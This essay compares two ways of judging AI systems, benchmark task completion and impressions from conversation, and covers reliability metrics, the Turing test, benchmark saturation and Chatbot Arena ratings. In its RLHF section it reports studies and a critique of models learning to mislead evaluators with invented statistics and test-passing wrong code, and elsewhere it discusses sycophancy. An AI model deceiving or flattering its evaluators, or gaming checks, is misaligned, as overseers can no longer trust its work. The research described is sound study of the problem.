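# Measuring AI Progress: Reliable Task Completion Versus Impressions from Conversation

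## Two ways to judge what an AI system can do

People judge how capable an AI system is in two main ways. They talk to it and form an impression, or they give it tasks and count how often it completes them correctly. The two methods often give different results for the same system, and some of the argument over how fast AI is improving is between people who rely on different methods.

Most of the systems in question are language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request, or "prompt". ChatGPT is a language model that people use through a chat window. Developers can also surround a model with extra software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory file or a place to run code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than a hundred experts wrote for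 policymakers, calls this software a scaffold. An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it pursue a goal through many steps by planning, acting, checking the result and acting again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them, so that evaluators can compare systems. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same model may do better or worse with a different scaffold.

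### A question about a spreadsheet, then the whole report

Suppose a manager pastes a sales spreadsheet into a chat window and asks why profit fell in March. The model replies that discounts doubled in one region, points to the rows, and explains how discounts reduce the margin. The manager asks a follow-up question and gets another clear answer. This is good evidence that the model can read a table of this kind, that its explanation fits what the manager already knew about the business, and that a person can steer it with questions. But the evidence is limited, because the manager chose the question, checked only the rows on the screen, and saw one of the many answers the model might have produced.

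The following week, the manager gives an agent the whole monthly report. By Friday, the agent has to collect files from four regional offices, reconcile the totals with the ledger, redraw the charts and write two pages of commentary. The report fails if a total is wrong, even if it looks good. The manager can now see whether the agent opens the right files, whether it notices that one office sent February's figures twice, and whether it stops or invents something when a file is missing.

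An error rate too low to notice in a chat can still make a system unreliable on a long task, because errors can occur at every step. If a report takes 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, the whole report comes out right about 74% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is about 21%. This is only a rough guide, because real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes and their errors tend to cluster.

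Checking only the finished report also misses things. A manager who sees only the file can't tell whether the agent reconciled the totals or happened to receive clean data. A grade of "fail" doesn't distinguish a typing slip from a fabricated ledger, and asking the agent a few questions in chat might reveal the difference faster than waiting for another month's report. Completing the task may not be enough either. In *How Do You Measure AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Lydia Chilton gives the example of a sales email to a stranger. A model can write one that looks exactly as it should, but the sender still needs to know whether it got the desired reply.

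### Best, average and dependable

"Capable" can refer to the best a system can do, what it does on average, or what people can count on it to do. Suppose an agent produces the same monthly report six times from the same files and gets five right. Its average is five in six, or 83%. Any four of those runs include at least one correct report, so the agent scores 100% when judged by its best result. Its score for reliability is the chance that all four are right, which is one in three because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the bad run. Researchers write the 100% figure as pass@4 and the 33% figure as pass^4.

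Which number matters depends on the job. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs needs only one good proof and can throw away the rest, while the manager needs a correct report every month.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured all three on the same material. The authors, who work at Google, wrote 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models tried every question six times, and from those tries the researchers estimated how often a model would succeed at least once in 16 tries at a group (four per question), and how often it would succeed on all 16. Four of the models give an idea of the spread:

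| Model | At least 1 of 16 tries right | A single try right | All 16 tries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100.0% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The four models are practically the same at their best, but the first leads the last by 74 points in reliability. A reader also can't work out reliability from the average score. If Claude Opus 5.5 failed at random on 8.8% of tries, it would get all 16 tries right on only about 23% of questions. It got all 16 right on 63% of them because its failures are concentrated on particular questions.

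The gap between the columns matters more than the absolute scores, which are harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had already failed it, so ordinary easy questions would probably produce higher scores. The questions are also easy only in a relative sense, since human raters working alone and without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models achieved on a single try. The study has no human figure for 16 tries in a row.

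*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average also hides where the failures fall. Two agents could each finish 80% of their reports, with one always failing on reports that involve foreign currency and the other failing one report in five with no pattern. The manager can do the foreign-currency reports by hand, but has to check everything the erratic agent produces. The paper therefore treats reliability as separate from average success and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. On this account, a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits.

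Headline benchmark scores are usually averages over single attempts. In a conversation, users see only an attempt or two, and they interpret the results according to whichever sense of "capable" they have in mind. They take a single brilliant answer as evidence of what the system can do, or a single absurd one as evidence that nobody can trust it.

### Turing's game and OpenAI's charter

The classic proposal to judge a machine by its conversation is that of Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Alan Turing, a British mathematician, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and put a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Typing keeps voice and appearance out of the judgement. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average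 interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of deciding correctly. (Experimenters have since run versions of the game with real people.)

Under Turing's rules, the players may boast as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so the game does not test whether they can do practical work. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the player answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, so the player has failed at the arithmetic, but the error may do no harm in the game. It could even help the player pass as human, since Turing remarks elsewhere in the paper that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would expose a man pretending to be a machine.

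The best-known statement of the other idea, that AI should be measured by the work it can do, is in OpenAI's charter. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the new charter on 10 April of that year. It defines artificial general intelligence, the advanced AI OpenAI hopes to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition even if it were tedious to talk to. A definition based on paid work is obviously useful to investors, and Brockman and Sutskever repeated it almost word for word in *The OpenAI Mission* when they announced OpenAI LP, a new legal structure meant in particular to raise more capital.

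The definition is incomplete as a measure. The charter lists no tasks and sets no pass mark, and "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. "Outperform" is also ambiguous. A system might do better than the typical accountant on average and still send out an invented balance sheet once a year, and the charter gives no way to decide whether that counts as outperforming. More recently, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission without the economic definition. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that users should "reliably be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks". This standard is still based on value, but "reliably", a word the charter never uses, also requires that people can count on the result.

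### Construct validity, saturation and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A benchmark can lack validity because its task doesn't represent the phenomenon well or its metric doesn't capture performance on the task. For example, AIME is a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators, so its problems keep the arithmetic simple, and a high score is poor evidence of ability on problems with large numbers.

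Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. The review stops at 2024, and some newer benchmarks draw on paid work, but the problem remains. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most benchmarks still use self-contained tasks that are easy to check, while workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may not agree on whether someone did them well. Impressions have the same weakness. The manager who concludes that the model can produce the monthly report because it explained March's profits well hasn't tested whether it can produce the report.

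A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, where random guessing scores 25%. The best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so honest scores can't go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

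Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a formula. They take the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divide the difference by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index approaches 1 as the gaps between the leading models' scores become too small to distinguish from noise. Clustered scores count as full saturation only if they are near the highest score the test seems to allow. Clustering at lower scores counts as stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

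Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated. That figure is less solid than their ranking of the benchmarks because it depends on a technical choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, their formula discounts the number of questions by replacing it with its square root. For a test of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the saturation index is about 0.78 with the discount, which they class as high, and practically zero without it. When they removed the discount, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band.

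Conversation may saturate too. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* quotes Altman telling reporters in August 2025 that models "have already saturated the chat use case". He gave no measurement with the remark. The article also mentions users who found the new GPT-5 impersonal compared with GPT-4, and OpenAI then restored the older model for some subscribers. Those users could still tell the two models apart by their manner, while GPT-5 scored higher on several benchmarks.

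Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The clearest example in AI is test questions appearing in training data. A model trained on a benchmark's questions can repeat memorised answers, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose this. Some of the leakage is accidental, but Goodhart's law applies when a developer chooses training data or picks between versions of a model with the score in mind. The usual defence is to keep test questions secret, but Akhtar and colleagues found that this did little to delay saturation. Only 4 of their 60 benchmarks had secret questions, so the comparison rests on little data.

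Approval can become a target in the same way. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and an answer can please a rater without being more accurate. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users sycophancy. In the manager's example, a supplier has a reason to polish the explanations if its fee depends on customer satisfaction, or to let the agent mark reports as finished if the fee depends on finished reports.

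### Opinion and counting on both sides

Task tests involve opinion at several points. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 13% used human ratings for at least part of the scoring, and 17% used another language model as a judge. People also choose the tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* grew out of embarrassing model errors that users had shared on social media, and it includes a question only if reviewers agreed that failing it would look absurd.

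The conversational method has used statistics from the beginning. Turing suggested using a number of interrogators and compiling figures on how often they were right. Public leaderboards now ask users to vote between pairs of answers and convert the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, according to Communications of the ACM. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so a ranking based on votes may well use more careful statistics than a typical table of test scores.

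A more useful distinction is when someone sets the standard. A user in a chat decides what counts as a good answer after reading it, and may decide differently next time. People who write a task test set the standard before any system has answered, even if a person must then apply it. In the monthly report, the totals are right if they match the ledger. A reader has to judge the commentary, but the manager can still write down beforehand what it has to cover.

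## What people infer from talking to a model

After ten minutes of chat, most people have a view of what a model could do on real work. That view depends on what they paid attention to, how far they generalized from a good answer to other tasks, and whether they noticed the wrong answers. Researchers have run experiments on each of these factors. Many of the experiments used models that are now years out of date, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do. The findings about how people judge models are probably less dated, although users may have learned something since.

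### ELIZA and the three-party Turing test

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chat program that could imitate a psychotherapist. The program contained no knowledge of any subject. It searched the user's text for keywords and followed fixed rules to turn the user's words into a question. Some people still credited it with understanding, and researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to attribute humanlike qualities to a simple program.

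In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested ELIZA and three language models in a modern version of Turing's game. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with another participant and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

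The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games they also gave it the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much about the world.

| System | Prompt | Games in which the interrogator picked it as the human |
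|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | With persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person almost three times in four when it used the persona, and about half as often when it didn't. Its knowledge and reasoning were the same in both conditions, and the persona even included instructions to hide some of what it knew. GPT-4o had one of the lowest rates, no better than ELIZA's, although it could write working programs and summarise a contract while ELIZA could only rephrase what people typed. The test therefore can't be measuring the ability to do useful work.

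The interrogators' behaviour explains a lot of this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation. A lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for calling someone human. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI, so gullibility alone doesn't explain the verdicts. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made interrogators consistently more accurate across the two groups.

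Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. They don't accept that the models won through superficial tricks alone, because a model has to seem more human than the person in the other window. This is a fair point about imitation. A model that can stay in character for five minutes could do some customer service jobs or commit some kinds of fraud.

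### From one answer to the next task

In ordinary use nobody is trying to unmask the machine. People want to know what they can hand over to it, and they work this out from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. It matters because people choose which questions a model gets. If $f$ is a model and $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 when it answers question $x$ correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then its performance in use is

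$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the model's work that question $x$ makes up. On a benchmark those shares are the same for every model. In use they depend on what people believe about this particular model, and so a better model can end up with worse results.

In their example, two models can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model is therefore at least as good on every question. Suppose users of the first model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, while users of the second see it handle multivariable calculus and assume it can do all three. If the second model's users divide their questions equally among the three subjects, it is wrong a third of the time, while the first model is always right on the questions it gets.

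Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, had gaps like this. It worked out a quantity in an economics problem but got a separate basic arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked which footballers had swapped positions in one question but failed on another with nearly the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

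Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. People didn't revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that were likely to change minds. The revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn to predict them. In BERT's predictions, people change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

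The researchers then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score how well those beliefs matched eight models' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest at 0.466. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. Under that weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest at 0.392.

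The paper presents this as a reversal in which larger models create false confidence. The evidence for a reversal is thin, since the gap is 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a model's estimate of what people believe. The near-tie is still informative, because the score weights errors so heavily that it mostly reflects how much people doubted the model on questions it went on to get wrong. The figures imply that people were slightly over 60% confident on those questions and about as confident with GPT-4 as with Alpaca, so although GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, people were no better at predicting them.

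People may be applying what they know about other people to models. Someone who can do multivariable calculus almost certainly learned single-variable calculus first, but a model needn't acquire skills in that order. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence for this explanation. It reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted what an AI would choose in problems about risk, waiting for money and sharing money with someone else. As a group, they overestimated how closely the AI's average choice would match the average human choice. Individually, they expected it to choose as they had. In the risk problems, they projected their own preferences onto the AI at least as strongly as onto other people, and those with more experience of AI didn't do this significantly less. The experiment was about preferences rather than skills, so it supports the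 explanation only indirectly.

### Fluent answers and wrong ones

Both of the inferences above depend on the person having judged the model's answer correctly, and people often misjudge answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) further trained open models to imitate ChatGPT, using ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which system wrote which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and the researchers say the quality surprised them too.

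Training open models to imitate ChatGPT did not improve their benchmark scores, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger open model scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training did change the form of the answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation answer about a machine-learning algorithm had the same opening overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT's, but was wrong throughout.

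The crowd workers were partly right. The original models often ignored instructions, and the imitations improved on them by staying on task. The workers also had no special expertise, so experts might have done better. The researchers left out programming questions because these workers couldn't check them reliably. Narrow task tests can also mislead. When the researchers trained the larger model on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in Natural Questions, its score on that test rose to 27. Anyone who looked only at that score would have thought the model had nearly caught up with ChatGPT.

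When developers train a model on people's ratings, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the people who check the answers. In one part, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. In another, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

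| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, general preference votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Reading questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

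The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the second row, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time. Those judging programs were still making an effort, as they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote a few more tests for it. After training, the models supported wrong answers with plausible but invented statistics, and wrote tangled, incorrect programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator would think of.

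Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and questioned whether any of this came from normal RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward model for the reading task was never given the passage. The model in training received a version cut so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, so it could learn only to be convincing. When they repeated the experiment with general preference votes, full passages and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared from their simulation.

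The second version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that shortening inputs is common where developers lack computing power. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with little time can't check long documents either.

The critics have the stronger argument, because the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention these features. But the cuts can't be the full explanation, because when the critics reintroduced them and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the misleading behaviour still didn't return. The critics also tested only one of the three settings and didn't rerun the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on user feedback can produce models that mislead people, and that it has done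 so in real products (the usual example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025).

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to models, but better evidence about evaluators. Regardless of how the models became persuasive, experienced people who could see the passage and had money at stake accepted far more of their wrong answers.

### Why users still test models by hand

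People who work with models every day still judge them by trying them out, which they call vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, of whom 82% had done it. When judging an answer, 92% considered whether it was correct, 59% whether it was clear, and 41% whether it fitted their way of working. 86% had at some point used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

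These percentages are rough. Even a random sample of 51 would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited on social media, 94% of the respondents were AI experts or other technical people, and 92% used AI daily, so the survey is little evidence of how an accountant or a nurse judges a chatbot. Respondents in the 86% could have answered "yes" because of one surprising model in several years of use, and their answer doesn't show whether the feeling or the benchmark was right. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that heavy technical users commonly vibe-test, and that most of them care about correctness when they do.

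Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube, and used language models and manual checks to classify what the reviewers did. The reviewers tailored the tests to themselves, choosing the type of task, how much background to supply and how vague to leave the request. They also judged the answers by their own criteria, such as tone, mental effort, or how the model dealt with ambiguity. Two reviewers can therefore run the same prompt, read the same pair of correct answers and reasonably disagree about which model is better.

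The researchers then automated the process to test whether this kind of tailoring changes the result. They invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard programming problems the way each user might ask them. Other language models acted as judges, comparing pairs of answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer worked, it won; otherwise the judges decided on qualities such as clarity and tone. The table gives the share of problems on which the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from the same company.

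| Imagined user | Original problem | Reworded, nothing personal added | Rewritten for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

In the first row, the smaller, weaker model won almost every comparison for a beginner on the original problems, but lost most of them once the request mentioned the beginner's needs. The original problems asked for code, and GPT-5.1 tended to reply with a short solution, while the smaller model wrote long answers in the style of a tutor. When the prompt asked for something a beginner could follow, GPT-5.1 provided it. Rewording the request without mentioning the beginner's needs made almost no difference.

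The evidence for this result is weak. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the language models' judgments. They agreed with the models 89% of the time on the original problems, but agreement was low on the personalised ones, and the researchers call that part inconclusive. The reversals may partly reflect the judging models' biases. Personal rewriting also changed the prompts' length, context and requested style at the same time, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. Still, the result is interesting because a standard score leaves out whether an answer suits the person who asked.

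### Mollick's job interview

In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick proposes a stricter way to judge models from conversation. He likes informal tests, such as asking image models for an otter on a plane, or language models for a paragraph about a character who has 47 words left to speak in their lifetime and is holding their newborn. In late 2025, one leading model lost count of the words, and another wrote fine phrases in a story that didn't quite make sense. He thinks such tests can be enough for a person choosing a writing assistant.

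He thinks a company that will use a model for thousands of decisions needs more, and should treat the choice like hiring. It should collect realistic tasks from its own work, run each one several times because answers vary, have experts grade the results, and compare the models directly. His template is GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts graded work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced it.

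The interview can also cover questions that have no answer key. Mollick described a company that would deliver guacamole by drone to several models, and asked each one ten times to rate the idea's chances from 1 to 10. He would have rated it 2 or lower. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed a lot between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot gave high ratings, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave lower ones. A company that takes advice from a model that always adds three or four points will fund different projects than it would with a less generous model. After only one conversation, its managers couldn't tell whether a high rating was due to the quality of the idea or the model's tendency to rate ideas highly.

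Like a personal test, Mollick's method has the advantage of letting the company choose the tasks and decide what matters, but the company sets the standard before reading the answers. The process is time-consuming. In GDPval, graders needed more than an hour per question, and a company would have to repeat the exercise whenever a major new model appeared.

### Overrated and underrated models

People often suspect that impressions from conversation favor the model with the nicest personality. In 2025 some close observers of AI argued that this explained much of the affection for certain Claude models, and the reports that an updated GPT-4o "felt smarter" when mainly its manner had changed. Others replied that personality couldn't account for what they saw in their own work. One researcher had repeatedly given models notes for mathematical proofs. Earlier models had produced only fake mathematics,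 while newer ones could turn the notes into mostly correct definitions and formulas, though they still made mistakes when they had to add their own steps.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) provides direct evidence against the simple suspicion that people think a chatbot is more capable when it seems more humanlike. Researchers gave 2,400 people in several countries chatbots that differed in how humanlike and how sociable they were. Participants rated the most humanlike version as more humanlike, but not as significantly more intelligent or competent. This is consistent with the imitation experiment, where confident, well-organised prose misled crowd workers because it makes a writer look like an expert. Warmth makes a chatbot look like a person, and participants in the 2025 study seemed able to distinguish that from expertise.

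Impressions can also be too harsh. In spring 2025, the founder of a start-up that used models to find security flaws in software made a complaint that other founders recognised. The company's results had jumped when it switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Models released in the following months had higher benchmark scores, but only later versions of Claude helped the team find more flaws, and those gains were small. The founder suspected that some companies were training on the test questions, and that the benchmarks consisted of short puzzles unlike real work. He also thought developers had trained the models to sound clever in conversation. When asked to report only serious flaws, the models kept listing possible ones, which looks diligent in a chat but gives a security team too many false alarms.

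Cheating couldn't fully explain the public test results, because a search company with its own unpublished questions ranked the models in much the same order. Other developers pointed out that the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, needed different prompts and scaffolds, so the start-up may have been testing its old software as much as the new models. But another engineer in the same trade had seen the same lack of progress, and the start-up was relying on its own internal test of the actual job, not just an impression. The dispute was over conflicting results from private and public tests, and the private test was closer to what customers paid for.

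Programmers did notice that later models were better, but it took them a while. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke recalls that the mood about GPT-5 was very negative when it came out in August 2025. Three months later, he considered it a very strong model for agents, and a version of it for programming had become his first choice. The only test he trusts is to give a model the problem he is already working on. This is slow because he has to do the work himself to know whether the model's solution is any good.

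Goedecke argues that quick prompts are a poor way to judge strong models, because these models now pass nearly all the obvious ones. Earlier models could fail when asked where a ball was after someone put it in a box and put the box in a pocket. Drawings are also hard to compare. If one model puts a cycling pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it isn't clear which drawing is better.

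Goedecke explains why progress might seem to stop even if it hasn't. A weak chess player would have noticed computers getting better until they began to beat him every time. After that, further improvements would all look the same to him. Similarly, someone chatting with models would feel rapid progress, then a plateau once the models knew more than they did about the subject. The comparison depends on Goedecke's assumption that nobody has an objective measure of chess strength, but a weak player can set two engines against each other and count the wins without understanding the moves. When people can check results this way, their own ability no longer limits how well they can judge progress. People would also feel a plateau if progress had stopped, so the feeling can't show whether it has.

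### How impressions go wrong

Most of the errors in these studies have a fairly cheap check.

- People judge manner when they mean to judge ability. A persona doubled GPT-4.5's success in the game that Jones and Bergen ran. A user can ask the same question with instructions for a different tone and see whether the verdict changes.
- They assume that success on one task carries over to its neighbours, as Vafa and colleagues found. The remedy is to try the neighbouring task, especially if it seems too easy to bother with.
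- They expect the model to choose as they would, a habit that experience didn't noticeably reduce in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. Asking for the model's choice before stating one's own makes the difference visible.
- They take confident, tidy prose for knowledge, like the crowd workers in the study by Gudibande and colleagues. Checking two or three facts in the answer tells them more than reading it again.
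- They accept wrong answers that come with a persuasive defence. The evaluators recruited by Wen and colleagues did so even while working harder, so effort alone isn't a safeguard. Working out the answer before reading the model's argument may help.
- They try a prompt once. Mollick asked ten times before he described a model as optimistic.
- They use questions that every strong model can answer, or dismiss a model in its first week, two mistakes that Goedecke describes. A better question is one that the user's current model fails.
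- They recommend to everyone what suits themselves. In the simulations by Itzhak and colleagues, the beginner and the advanced developer preferred different models on identical problems, so a review is more useful if it describes the reviewer's work.
- They misjudge the time a model saves. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI and needed 86, and experienced developers have made a similar mistake about their own speed. A clock is enough to catch this one.

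## Ranking models by mass preference votes

One person's judgment of a model depends on that person's questions and tastes. Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers opened in 2023, ranks models by combining the votes of many people who don't know which models they are judging. The site later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June of that year, users had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

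### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before choosing the better answer, declaring a tie or clicking "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get so many strangers to score answers by the same standard. Most votes follow a very short conversation, with an average of 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024.

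Counting each model's wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength, $\xi$, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

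The second version uses ratings, $R$, on the chess rating scale, where one unit of $\xi$ is about 174 points. A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely.

If A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the gap is 100 points. Since $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, A should win about 64% of the votes in which people pick a winner. With a 10-point lead, A should win only about 51% of those votes.

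The formula can also compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This works only if strength is a single quantity. If A is better at programming and C is better at poetry, which one wins more often depends on what people ask. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. Ratings therefore don't show whether either answer was good.

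Each rating has a confidence interval. Chiang and colleagues set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. A list sorted only by rating makes the order look more certain than it is.

### What more votes can fix

Pooling votes evens out personal quirks. If one voter hates bullet points and another loves them, their votes roughly cancel. Pooling also reduces the effect of luck, since quadrupling the number of votes halves the margin of error.

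Collecting more votes doesn't cancel out errors that most voters share. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a long answer with a false date to a short correct one, because hardly anyone checks the date. Going from 100 votes to a million would shrink the margin of error on that 60% from about ten points to a tenth of a point, but the wrong answer would still win.

Averaging also hides real differences between people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticises pooled rankings for assuming that users share preferences. It computed separate rankings for 115 active Arena users and found that these diverged sharply from the overall ranking. Some of the divergence is probably noise, because one person casts far fewer votes than a crowd. But the divergence also fits the evidence from vibe-testing, where people judge the same answers by different criteria.

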